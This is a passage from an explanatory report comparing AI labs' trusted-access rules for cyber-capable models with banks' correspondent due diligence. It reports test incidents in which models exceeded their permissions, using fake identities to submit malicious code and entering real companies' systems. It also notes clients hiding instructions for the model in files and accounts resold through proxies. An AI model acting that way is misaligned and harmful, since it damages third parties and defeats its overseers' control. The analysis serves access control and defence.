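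It can lead to a bad decision even when the bank would pay for all the damage itself. In the earlier example, a bank that bore the full loss would refuse the extra developer, because the expected damage exceeded the savings. But suppose meeting the deadline is worth $10,000 to the manager, and a disaster would get them fired, a personal loss of $200,000. At the example's one-in-a-thousand risk, the manager's expected loss is only $200, so approving the developer looks worthwhile to them. However large the damage to the bank, the manager can't lose more than their own career and savings.

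The same conflict helps explain how an impostor can keep a job. A manager who receives good work on time has no reason to question who is doing it, and replacing a productive employee would risk missing the next deadline. The North Korean cases fit this explanation, although they don't show that any manager suspected the truth and ignored it.

The bank could give the decision to a security officer who gains nothing from the red team's output. But the officer would take the blame for misuse and get no credit for the flaws the team finds, which is a reason to refuse too many people. If the officer refuses people who need the model, a tester may lend them a login, and the bank will no longer know who is using it.

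Dividing the decision would be better. The manager would explain why the developer needs access, HR would confirm that the developer belongs to the team named in the application, and the administrator would add the account only after both had done so. The developer would then need either a real transfer to the red team or a broader approval from Anthropic. This would take very little time for a team of thirty. A four-person testing firm can't divide the decision this way, because its founder may be the manager, the HR department and the administrator. Nobody at a firm that small is independent enough to check the decision, so the lab has a stronger reason to do its own monitoring of the access.

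### The agent with a tester's permissions

An AI agent can exceed its permission even when the person who started it is who they claim to be. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test. The testers deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. It took several unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Anthropic later judged this behaviour severe.

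In four other incidents, Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

These incidents happened in safety tests, not at approved customers, and the tested models lacked the cyber safeguards of released versions. A customer's approval relaxes those safeguards only for certain work, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a bank's agent would go wrong. But checking the user is not enough to prevent such incidents, since none involved a dishonest employee or stolen password. Anthropic blamed weak operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a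 narrow task.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth had happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other cases as serious. A bank that reads only the final report of an overnight test could easily miss that an agent had strayed onto someone else's server.

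Before each run, the bank could have a program try to reach an outside address and cancel the job if the connection succeeds. This would probably have prevented the four incidents that began with a configuration error. It would not work for the UK institute's test, where the agent was supposed to have internet access. An agent like that needs a short list of permitted sites, and a person must approve any attempt to create an account or publish code. Anthropic already requires red teams to attest that they restrict outgoing connections, but the bank's attestation covers only its set-up when it applied. A single configuration error can remove those restrictions before Ruth's program runs.

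## What happens when access is passed on to other companies?

Onward access is the use of an approved organisation's access by or for someone outside it. For example, the bank might not have the lab's approval itself, but pay an approved security company to analyse suspicious files overnight using the lab's model. The lab knows the security company, and the security company knows the bank, but only the bank knows which of its employees sent in a file.

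Each extra company adds another chance of error. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lab's decision is correct for 99% of the organisations it approves, and each organisation's decision is correct for 95% of the people it lets in. If the errors are independent, about 6% of users shouldn't have access (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). If a security company sits between the lab and these organisations, and is correct for 95% of the clients it approves, that share rises to about 11%.

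Passing on access also makes it harder for the lab to respond to misuse. The lab can suspend the account of a bank tester who misuses its model, but if the misuse comes through the security company, the lab may see only the company's login. It can then cut off the company, along with all its honest clients, or ask who was responsible and wait for an answer. Banks have the same difficulty with nested accounts, in which one bank's account at another also carries payments for a third.

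The company that passes on access may itself be dishonest. Ansari analyses the company that deploys a model separately from the model's developer and users because the deployer can itself cause harm, for instance by lying about which model it is running.

### Who may prompt the model

By default, Anthropic's programme covers only internal use, which it defines as security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Bug bounty research also counts as internal if the organisation does it independently rather than for a client. The classification therefore depends on whom the work is for, even when someone else owns the systems being tested. If a bank hires an outside firm to test its systems, Anthropic wants the firm to apply for itself. Otherwise the bank would be vouching for people whose personnel files it has never seen.

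Anthropic divides the work security companies do for clients into three categories. In a managed service, the security company's staff use Claude and review the results, and the client receives only finished work. In a constrained product, the client uses software that the security company built for defensive security. An unconstrained product is any other product for clients, such as a chat window where they can type their own prompts. Clients of a managed service or constrained product can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products.

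A client who can write prompts is effectively a user of the model, but the security company may have met only the client's purchasing staff and not the people writing the prompts. When the company's own staff write the prompts, the people steering the model are the ones it vouched for. This distinction fits Anthropic's view that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly.

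Giving clients the model's raw output is a separate danger. Suppose the model writes a working exploit to confirm a flaw in the bank's login page. The bank needs to know that the flaw is real and how to fix it, and the security company's staff can leave the exploit out of their report. If the bank saw everything the model produced, it would get the exploit too.

A client can influence the model without prompting it. The client might hide instructions to the model in a file, or submit a competitor's software for a security review. A clear description of an unpatched flaw helps an attacker even without an exploit, so the security company has to check that clients own what they submit or have permission to test it. Staff can ask before starting a job, but an automatic product may have nobody to do the asking. That is a good reason to be stricter with products. Anthropic accepts constrained products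 only for Defense Access, while its published rules set no such limit for managed services.

A security company can apply to serve clients only after Anthropic has approved it for internal use, and each service or product needs its own approval. An application for a managed service explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, while one for a product explains what the product does, who uses it and how. Both must name a security contact and an officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, compared with about two weeks for a red team. Its published requirements don't include a client list, so Anthropic approves the design of the service and leaves the security company to vouch for the customers.

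The applicant must also accept a contract called the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, part of its general customer agreement, leave conditions like these to separate programme terms that applicants see before they get access. The general agreement therefore doesn't show whether a partner must keep records about its clients or report misuse by them. Anthropic does state publicly that it can remove a company from the programme for serving customers without approval.

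Companies that serve customers also have to keep their internal access separate from customer traffic. In the Claude Console, they can put customer traffic in a workspace without the Defense Access grant. A small firm on a Team plan can't do this, because the grant covers its whole account. Once it has the grant, it can't use that account to serve any customers until Anthropic approves the service.

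### OpenAI's partner programme

OpenAI prohibits Daybreak customers from reselling their access, embedding it in a product or relaying requests for anyone else. It directs companies that want to serve clients to a separate partner programme, which it expanded on August 10, 2026. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists sixteen partners, including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Partners can use Daybreak Blue or Red, depending on the work, but their clients do not get access to the models.

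OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the programme's current web page, describes two ways to take part, which closely match the two categories that Anthropic allows. Product integrations put the model inside a limited workflow that gives customers "curated outputs". In managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result.

| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the client gets | Anthropic | OpenAI |
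|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The security company's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Accepts applications | Through the partner programme |
| Constrained product | Software that the security company built | Limited results | Accepts applications for Defense Access | Through the partner programme |
| Unconstrained product | The client | Possibly the raw output | Not yet available | Not among the programme's two routes |

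The two labs examine partners differently. OpenAI's engineers help each partner build and validate its product, including the safeguards, before launch. OpenAI can therefore see how the product handles a file from a dishonest client, which it couldn't learn from an application form. OpenAI also appears willing to allow more permissive access inside products than Anthropic does. Cisco is testing both Blue and Red in scanners that inspect add-ons for AI agents, whereas Anthropic's constrained products can have only its entry tier.

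OpenAI says partners' work "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, which doesn't commit every partner to all of these safeguards. It also doesn't specify whether a partner verifies its own staff, the client company or the client's employees. OpenAI's two descriptions of the programme don't set out partners' contractual duties, so an outsider can't tell how much of the checking OpenAI has handed over.

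A partner may join the programme before its clients have a product to use. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* reported that the security company Darktrace would first work with OpenAI to evaluate how its products could use the models.

### Cloud and software platforms

If the bank has its own approval but uses Claude through Amazon or Google, the bank still vouches for its testers. The cloud company only carries the requests, but it can affect how much the lab sees.

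An administrator who has proved control of the bank's cloud accounts can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects to the bank's approval, but linking them doesn't show Anthropic which employees or programs use them.

Anthropic may also be unable to see what they do. Under its service terms, Anthropic normally has no access to a customer's prompts and outputs when Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI hosts Claude, except for certain designated models, whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review. On Google Cloud Agent Platform, the bank has to accept a safety addendum for the model, then turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. Without data sharing, Anthropic would know who the customer was but couldn't see its requests.

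Anthropic's programme normally requires that a person can review requests flagged by its automated systems. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from its data retention rules. It plans to admit more organisations through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Oddly, the current arrangement limits the programme on Bedrock to customers Anthropic has agreed to watch less closely. Presumably it has already decided that it can do without the usual review for them.

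OpenAI also offers Daybreak on Bedrock, but there each tier has its own model name. A program gets Blue by requesting one version of GPT-5.6 and Red by requesting another. The bank therefore has to configure its Amazon settings to block the Red model for anyone who should have only Blue.

Software platforms can add another list of users. Cursor is a coding tool that sends programmers' requests to models from several companies. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes how a customer on its Enterprise plan gets access to Anthropic's programme. An administrator creates an "Organization Group", adds the security team, and applies to Anthropic through the group's settings. Once Anthropic approves, the administrator turns on the reduced safeguards for particular models. The reduced safeguards apply only to members of that group. Cursor's page lists models the programme covered before Anthropic introduced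 its three tiers in October, so some details may have changed.

These groups are separate from the ones that Cursor copies from a company's directory through SCIM, so after a transfer like Ruth's, somebody has to remove the employee from the Cursor group as well.

Cursor takes on none of the programme's obligations. Any agreement is between the bank and Anthropic, and Cursor checks every two hours whether Anthropic has approved the bank. Cursor's usual privacy settings don't apply to requests made under the programme, because Anthropic's data rules govern them. The division of responsibility is clear on paper, but the bank has to configure another system correctly and rely on another company's security.

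### Accounts for resale

Some companies pass on access without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. They had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted from the model |
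|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so these companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

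Spreading the traffic made each account less conspicuous. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so its average must have been above 3,400. Many of the prompts were harmless when read one at a time. Anthropic identified the companies by comparing accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical details that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

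Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence, although it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies made a broader accusation in an advisory announced by the NSA (2026). The advisory named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the six had used billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models.

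The government advisory supports Anthropic's account and extends it to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It may not be fully independent evidence, because Anthropic shares technical details of these campaigns with the authorities.

Defense One (2026) reported that the companies reached the models through the labs' own APIs, remote cloud providers and third-party aggregators. An aggregator offers many companies' models through one connection. If each business sees only its own part of the traffic, none may notice a pattern that would be obvious in the whole. Anthropic exchanges technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers, which helps with this problem.

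ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* describes a House of Representatives committee report which found that Chinese users kept their access to American labs' models through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after the labs tightened their controls. According to Lawfare, some agents recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. The lab then correctly verifies a real person who will never use the account.

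Anthropic named security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it strengthened verification for all three. None of this proves that anybody has resold access from a trusted access programme.

Limits on the number of users make large-scale resale harder. Sending 16 million requests through one Anthropic red team with 75 users would require an average of more than 213,000 requests per user. That should attract attention, although automated testing also produces a lot of traffic. Defense Access has no default limit on users, so a reseller could spread the requests across more of them.

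A limit does much less to stop someone who wants a single exploit. The founder of a small approved testing firm could type in a stranger's question and sell the answer. The lab would see an approved tester on an approved device making a typical request. It would be more likely to catch the sale if it sometimes asked the firm for the contract or written permission behind a particular job.

### Who owns the customer

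A company that can't get access in its own name may be able to buy it through a subsidiary. Anthropic's ban on sales in China therefore extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A testing firm in Singapore might have a genuine office, qualified staff and a clean business record, and still be ineligible because its parent company is in Beijing.

An ownership rule applies to different people than the nationality rule that the US government imposed in June. The government's order covered a Chinese citizen working for an American bank, whom Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't cover. Anthropic's rule does exclude an American who works for a Chinese company's subsidiary in London.

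A registration number shows that a company exists, but not necessarily who ultimately owns or controls it. The lab has to identify these people, called beneficial owners, which can be difficult even when every document is genuine. Suppose a parent company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the testing firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the parent only 36% of the firm. But the parent can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at the firm, so the parent controls both. The firm would pass a check based only on the multiplied stake, but fail one that traces control from company to company.

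Ownership can also change after approval. If the Singapore firm was independent when it applied and a Chinese company bought it a year later, its name, registration number and staff might all stay the same. To find out, the lab would need to either require the firm to report the sale or regularly check ownership itself. OpenAI's August terms include a duty to report material changes, but this helps only if the application form asked about ownership.

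Ownership restrictions are harder to apply when access is passed on, because the client has owners too. A Chinese company's London subsidiary can't buy Claude from Anthropic, but it could hire an approved British security company to test its systems. The subsidiary would then be buying a report rather than access to Claude. Anthropic's February statement covers commercial access to the model but not this case, so the security company would need to ask Anthropic or set a rule for its own clients.

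### The US proposal for cloud resellers

The US government has considered making companies responsible for their resellers' customer checks. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American providers of cloud infrastructure, such as rented computing power and storage. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), explains that each provider would need a written programme for identifying its customers and would have to ensure that its foreign resellers had one too.

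Providers and resellers would first collect enough information to tell whether a customer was American or foreign. For foreign customers, this would include a physical address, email addresses, phone numbers, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers and resellers would then have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and any customer with a foreign beneficial owner, including companies registered in America.

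The proposal also required providers to report transactions that could allow foreign customers to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Providers that broke the rules could face civil and criminal penalties. Critics worried that American cloud companies would lose business to foreign competitors because allied governments had not announced similar requirements.

The proposal's current status is unclear. The Commerce Department took comments on it until April 29, 2024. The department had based the proposal on two executive orders, from January 2021 and October 2023, and Ansari lists the second as revoked. The revocation weakened the proposal's legal basis but did not withdraw the proposal. Cloud companies would need to check whether the department has adopted a final version before treating it as current law.

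Even a final rule might not cover Ruth's requests. The proposal defined cloud infrastructure as a service on which customers can run software they choose. Renting a server from Amazon clearly fits that definition, but sending a prompt to Claude probably doesn't, because the customer is using a model that somebody else runs.

A lab could still borrow the idea. Anthropic already asks a security company how its managed service works and what clients receive. It could also ask how the company establishes who its clients are, who owns them and whether they have permission to test the systems they submit. The company could answer without revealing its full client list, but the lab would have to examine some client files to find out whether staff follow the procedures the company describes.

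## How do banks rely on each other's customer checks?

Banks have long had to decide how far to trust another company's checks on its clients. In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) provides accounts and payment services to another (the respondent), whose customers use them. The correspondent examines the respondent and mostly leaves it to check those customers, much as an AI lab examines an employer and leaves it to choose the testers.

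### One payment through three banks

Suppose Rosa owns a bakery company in Lima and wants to buy an $80,000 oven from a manufacturer in Ohio. Her bank has no American branch, but it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. The payment takes four steps.

1. Rosa tells the Lima bank to pay the manufacturer, and the bank takes the money from her company's account.
2. The Lima bank sends the New York bank a message with the names and account details of both companies.
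3. The New York bank takes $80,000 from the Lima bank's dollar account and sends it to the manufacturer's bank in Ohio.
4. The Ohio bank adds the money to the manufacturer's account.

| Bank | Whom it has checked | What it knows about Rosa's company | What it knows about the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | Rosa and her company | Identity documents, owners, account history | The payment details, and the invoice if it asked for one |
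| New York | The Lima bank | The details in the message | The details in the message |
| Ohio | The manufacturer | The details in the message | Identity documents, owners, account history |

The New York bank can compare the names in the message with sanctions lists and earlier payments from Lima, but it can't tell from the message whether Rosa's company really bakes bread. If she had opened her account with a forged identity card, the message would look the same.

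The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering in the FATF *Recommendations* (2012), which countries implement through their own laws. Recommendation 16 requires banks to send accurate information about the payer and certain details of the recipient, and to keep this information with the payment throughout the payment chain. FATF has since strengthened this rule, and countries have until 2030 to adopt the new version. FATF (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance in a consultation that closed on August 21. A fuller message would help the New York bank recognise Rosa, but the information would still come from the Lima bank.

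Now suppose the Lima bank sends three more payments of $80,000 for Rosa the following week, to companies that have nothing to do with baking. The New York bank's monitoring software flags them. Under FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), the New York bank would normally send the Lima bank a request for information after the payments have gone through. It might ask how long Rosa has been a customer, who owns her company, where the money came from and what she was buying.

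The Lima bank might reply that she is opening three cafés and attach the builders' invoices. If it answers late or vaguely, the New York bank may report the payments to the authorities as suspicious and reconsider how well the Lima bank manages its risks. The New York bank should also check whether its own systems would catch similar payments. For riskier relationships, it can monitor payments as they happen.

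### Ordinary, nested and payable-through accounts

Rosa's payment used an ordinary correspondent account. She had no direct access to the account in New York, so the Lima bank could have stopped the payment before sending the message.

With a nested account, the respondent also serves other banks. Suppose a bank in La Paz, Bolivia, has no account in New York and sends its customers' dollar payments through the Lima bank. The New York bank then depends on the Lima bank's opinion of the La Paz bank and on the La Paz bank's checks of its customers.

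FATF accepts nested accounts if the correspondent knows about them, understands where the nested banks do business, and receives payment messages that include everyone involved. The correspondent must also look for nested banks that the respondent has not disclosed. If the Lima bank claimed to serve only Peruvians, repeated payments from Bolivian addresses would be a clue that it had an undisclosed nested bank. But the Lima bank could hide the nested bank by leaving the Bolivian customers out of the messages and sending the payments in its own name.

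A payable-through account gives the respondent's customers direct use of the correspondent's account. Rosa could write a cheque on the account in New York, and the Lima bank might not find out until afterwards. Since the Lima bank may be unable to stop a payment in advance, FATF expects more of the New York bank. The New York bank must be able to identify the people using the account, and it must be satisfied that the Lima bank has checked them. The Lima bank must be able to hand over its records on any of them when asked.

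| Account | Who instructs the New York bank | Whose customer checks matter | Extra duty for the New York bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The Lima bank, for Rosa | The Lima bank's | None beyond examining the Lima bank |
| Nested | The Lima bank, for a customer of the La Paz bank | Both banks' | Understand the nested relationship and look for undisclosed ones |
| Payable-through | Rosa | The Lima bank's | Identify the users and be able to get their records |

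FATF also suggests that a company sending money for the public could keep one account for its own expenses and another for customers' transfers. A correspondent can then recognise an unusual transfer more easily, because customers' transfers aren't mixed with rent and salaries.

### What the correspondent has to find out

FATF's Recommendation 13 covers cross-border correspondent banking. A New York bank that provides correspondent services to a Lima bank, for example, must understand the Lima bank's business and use public information to judge its reputation and the quality of its supervision, including whether it has been investigated for money laundering. The New York bank must also assess the Lima bank's controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its own senior management must approve the relationship. Finally, it must confirm that the Lima bank is not a shell bank,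 which FATF defines as a bank that has no physical presence in the country where it is incorporated and licensed and does not belong to a supervised financial group.

Under FATF's guidance, the New York bank should ask what kinds of customers will use the account, how many payments they will make, and how large those payments will be. It can later compare these answers with the payments that arrive.

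FATF's Recommendation 13 requires the correspondent to "clearly understand" each bank's responsibilities, but it doesn't require a written contract. FATF's guidance recommends a contract to manage the risk. The contract could cover who may use the account, any limits on the size or type of payments, when the correspondent may ask about a customer, and how either side can end the arrangement. It should also explain how the correspondent will monitor the respondent's customer checks.

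FATF published the guidance because banks had been cutting off entire countries or types of customer to avoid managing the risks, a practice known as de-risking. Some of the confusion came from the phrase "know your customer's customer", which suggested that the New York bank had to check Rosa itself. FATF clarified that a correspondent has no duty to carry out due diligence on its respondents' individual customers, either when it opens the account or afterwards. This could solve only part of the problem, because FATF found that banks also closed accounts over low profits, large fines and the cost of conflicting regulations.

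If correspondents had to check their respondents' customers themselves, one with 1,000 respondents, each with 100,000 customers, would have to check 100 million people whom another bank had already checked. The disadvantage of FATF's approach is that the New York bank asks about Rosa only when something looks wrong, so it may never ask about a money launderer whose payments look like a bakery's.

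American regulators take the same position in FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, part of the manual that bank examiners use. (FFIEC is a council of federal financial regulators.) US banks have no general duty to check a foreign bank's customers, but they may need information about those customers to report suspicious activity or comply with sanctions.

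### American rules for foreign banks' accounts

Section 1010.610 in title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a US bank to assess the risk of each foreign correspondent account. The bank considers the respondent's business and record on money laundering, the purpose of the account, the history of the relationship, and the rules and supervision in the respondent's home country. It must then periodically check that the account's activity matches what it learned about the account's purpose.

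The regulation adds stricter duties for three groups of foreign banks:

- banks with an offshore licence, which bars them from doing business with the citizens, or in the currency, of the country that issued it
- banks licensed by a country that an international body has designated as uncooperative on money laundering, if the United States belongs to that body and agrees
- banks licensed by a country that the US Treasury has singled out for special measures over money laundering.

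For these banks, the US bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether other foreign banks use the account. For a payable-through account, the US bank must also obtain information, where appropriate, about who can direct payments and whose money they are using.

If the foreign bank is not publicly traded, the US bank must identify everyone who owns at least 10% of any class of its shares. Relatives count as one person, so three cousins with 4% each would together pass the threshold. Without this rule, a family could avoid scrutiny by dividing up its shares.

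FATF's extra duties for payable-through accounts apply regardless of the respondent's country. The US regulation specifies such duties only for the three groups, though FFIEC notes that a US bank may use the same measures for other accounts it considers high-risk. If Peru is in none of the groups and the Lima bank has an ordinary licence, whether the New York bank applies these measures depends largely on how it judges the risk.

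Section 1010.630, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, bans US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for foreign shell banks. US banks must also take reasonable steps to ensure that other foreign banks don't use their correspondent accounts to serve shell banks. To avoid being classed as a shell under the US definition, a bank needs a fixed address in a country where it may do business, at least one full-time employee there, operating records, and a licensing authority that can inspect it. FATF goes further by requiring "meaningful mind and management" in the country, which a local agent or a few junior staff can't provide. The US rule makes an exception for shell banks that belong to a supervised banking group.

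A US bank must also record who owns each foreign bank that isn't publicly traded, and who in the United States will accept legal papers on the foreign bank's behalf. The US bank can meet all these requirements by getting a certification from the foreign bank. The first certification is due within 30 days of opening the account, and the bank must renew it at least every three years, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Foreign Bank Recertifications* from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules.

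The certification protects the New York bank only under Section 1010.630. It covers who owns the Lima bank and whether a shell bank uses the account, but not whether the Lima bank checked Rosa's identity card properly. If the Lima bank changes hands a month after certifying, the New York bank might not find out for almost three years. But once the New York bank has reason to suspect that the information is wrong, it must investigate. If it can't confirm or correct the information within 90 days, it has to close the account within a commercially reasonable time.

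The New York bank is not liable to anyone for closing an account in line with these deadlines. This protects a bank that acts on a genuine suspicion, but it also makes closing a doubtful account legally safer than keeping it. That may encourage the de-risking that worries FATF.

The US bank must keep the documents for at least five years after the relationship ends. Section 1010.670 also allows the Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General to demand records about the correspondent account directly from the foreign bank, including records it keeps abroad. If officials notify the US bank that the foreign bank has failed to comply, the US bank has ten business days to end the relationship. The foreign bank therefore risks losing its dollar account if it refuses to produce records that the US bank has never seen.

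### The Wolfsberg questionnaire

A respondent bank with twenty correspondents could have to answer twenty versions of the same questions. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, publishes a standard form that a respondent can complete once and show to every correspondent. According to its *The Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) Publication Guidance* (2018), the group introduced the form to replace a 2004 questionnaire on money laundering and took advice from American and British regulators.

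A bank completing the Wolfsberg Group's *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2023) first gives its legal name, addresses, date of establishment and type of ownership. A privately owned bank must give details of its shareholders. The bank also lists the foreign branches that the questionnaire covers. A bank with strong controls at its headquarters might have weak ones in a branch that it left off the list.

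AML Intelligence's *Wolfsberg Group releases updated Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire* reported that version 1.4 added a section on fraud and questions about whistleblowing, virtual bank licences and the approval of sanctions policies. A new version does not invalidate completed forms, but the Wolfsberg Group advises each correspondent bank to have a written policy on when its customers must update their answers.

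The questionnaire's weakness is that respondent banks report on themselves. A bank that wants an account knows which answers will help, and it can easily tick a box confirming that it has a policy. FATF suggests the questionnaire only as a possible starting point for assessing a respondent's controls.

Some answers are easy to check against outside evidence. The New York bank can look up the Lima bank's licence in a regulator's register and its owners in a company register. Court and enforcement databases may list past penalties, and FATF and the International Monetary Fund publish assessments of countries' controls.

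Checking whether the controls work is harder. FATF expects the correspondent to confirm that somebody independent audits them, either an outside auditor or the respondent's internal audit department. For a riskier respondent, the correspondent might read the audit, interview the compliance staff, commission another review or visit in person.

Suppose the Lima bank answers that it screens every payment against sanctions lists. A copy of its policy would show only that it intends to. To test this, an auditor could put made-up payments containing sanctioned names through the software and count how many it stops. If the New York bank's own screening keeps catching names that the Lima bank should have stopped, either the answer was wrong or the two banks are using different lists.

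If a test reveals a problem, FATF wants the correspondent to raise it with the respondent's senior management and explain what has to change. The correspondent can refuse particular payments or withdraw some services in the meantime. It must end the relationship if it can't manage the risk, but FATF recommends considering these options first.

### When two banks share a customer

In the examples so far, Rosa is not the New York bank's customer. If she opened an account there in her own name, the New York bank would have to check her identity, and it might want to use the Lima bank's earlier check instead of repeating it. FATF covers this kind of reliance separately in Recommendation 17. FATF (2012) last updated the Recommendations in June 2026, but the wording of Recommendations 13 and 17 is the same as in the February 2025 edition.

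Countries may let a bank rely on a third party to identify a customer, identify the people who ultimately own a company, and establish what the account is for. The bank must get this information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. It must also satisfy itself that the third party is supervised and has proper procedures for checking customers and keeping records. Whether the bank can rely on a third party also depends on the risk in that party's country. The tasks a bank can hand over in this way do not include monitoring the account afterwards.

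Even when all these conditions hold, Recommendation 17 leaves "ultimate responsibility" with the bank that relies on the check. If the third party accepted a forged passport, the bank can't defend itself by pointing out that someone else examined it.

The American rule on identifying customers has a different result. Section 1020.220(a)(6) of eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* lets a bank rely on another financial institution's identity checks of a customer they share if three conditions hold. The reliance must be reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must be subject to US rules on anti-money-laundering programmes and have a federal regulator. It must also sign a contract to certify every year that it has such a programme and will carry out the agreed parts of the bank's identity checks.

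When the U.S. Treasury and the banking regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank meeting these conditions would not be responsible if the other institution failed to check a customer properly. Suppose a U.S. bank relies on a U.S. stockbroker's check of a customer, and the broker missed that the customer's driver's licence was forged. The bank would still be responsible under FATF's principle, but not under the American rule, provided that it had the contract and the certification and that its reliance was reasonable.

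The protection encourages banks to share checks, since a bank that remained fully responsible might prefer to repeat them. It also gives the Boston bank less reason to look closely at the broker's work. The requirement that reliance be reasonable limits this problem, because a bank that knew the broker was accepting forged licences could hardly meet it. The broker's own federal regulator can also act against it for poor checks.

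The New York bank could not use this protection if it relied on the Lima bank, because a Peruvian bank without a US federal regulator fails the second condition, whatever it signs. The protection also covers only particular checks, and a bank must still watch for suspicious payments. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* extended the arrangement to cover the identities of companies' beneficial owners as well as those of customers.

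### Executive Order 14406

Executive Order 14406, "Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System", which President Trump signed on May 19, 2026, is mainly about how banks treat customers without permission to work in the United States. Its red flags include foreign identity documents that hide who owns a company, and accounts opened with a taxpayer number by people whose immigration status nobody has verified, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Calls for Stricter Vetting by Financial Institutions* (2026).

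Ballard Spahr's *Executive Order Signals Major Shift In Federal Expectations For AML, Customer Identification* (2026) lists the executive order's deadlines. The Treasury had 60 days, until July 18, to issue an advisory on suspicious activity, and 90 days, until August 17, to propose stronger rules on customer due diligence. The Treasury and the other financial regulators had 180 days, until November 15, to consider changes to the identification rule, particularly for identity cards from foreign consulates.

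None of the directives that Ballard Spahr describes is specifically about correspondent accounts or about one bank relying on another's checks. The regulators could still change the conditions for reliance, which are part of the identification rule, when they revise that rule. But the order only required the Treasury to propose new due diligence rules and the regulators to consider changes to the identification rule, so neither deadline changed the law by itself. A bank drafting a reliance contract in December 2026 should check the current text of Section 1020.220, since the version described here was current on July 20.

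## Where did banks' reliance fail, and what carries over?

Correspondent banking depends on the respondent telling the truth about its customer checks, and on the correspondent acting on what it learns. One or both of these failed in three large enforcement cases. Danske Bank lied to its American correspondents, HSBC's American bank had a policy of not examining its sister banks, and Deutsche Bank kept a client for five years after giving it the worst possible risk score.

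### Danske Bank's false answers

When Danske, Denmark's largest bank, bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007, it acquired an Estonian business with many customers who lived elsewhere, including in Russia. These non-resident customers brought in more than half of the Estonian branch's profits over its lifetime. Many of them paid in dollars, so the branch needed accounts at American banks. Between 2007 and 2016, it moved about $160 billion through three of those banks for its non-resident customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske admitted was true. Prosecutors numbered the three banks instead of naming them.

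U.S. Bank 1 came close to uncovering the problem in September 2008, when its staff visited Estonia. The branch's employees told them that when an American bank asked about a suspicious customer, the branch would encourage the customer to split its business between two or three companies, which made the activity harder to spot. They also said the branch had no automated monitoring of payments. U.S. Bank 1 objected. In November, Danske's managers replied that U.S. Bank 1 had misunderstood. They promised monitoring software by the end of 2009, but the branch still had none in 2014.

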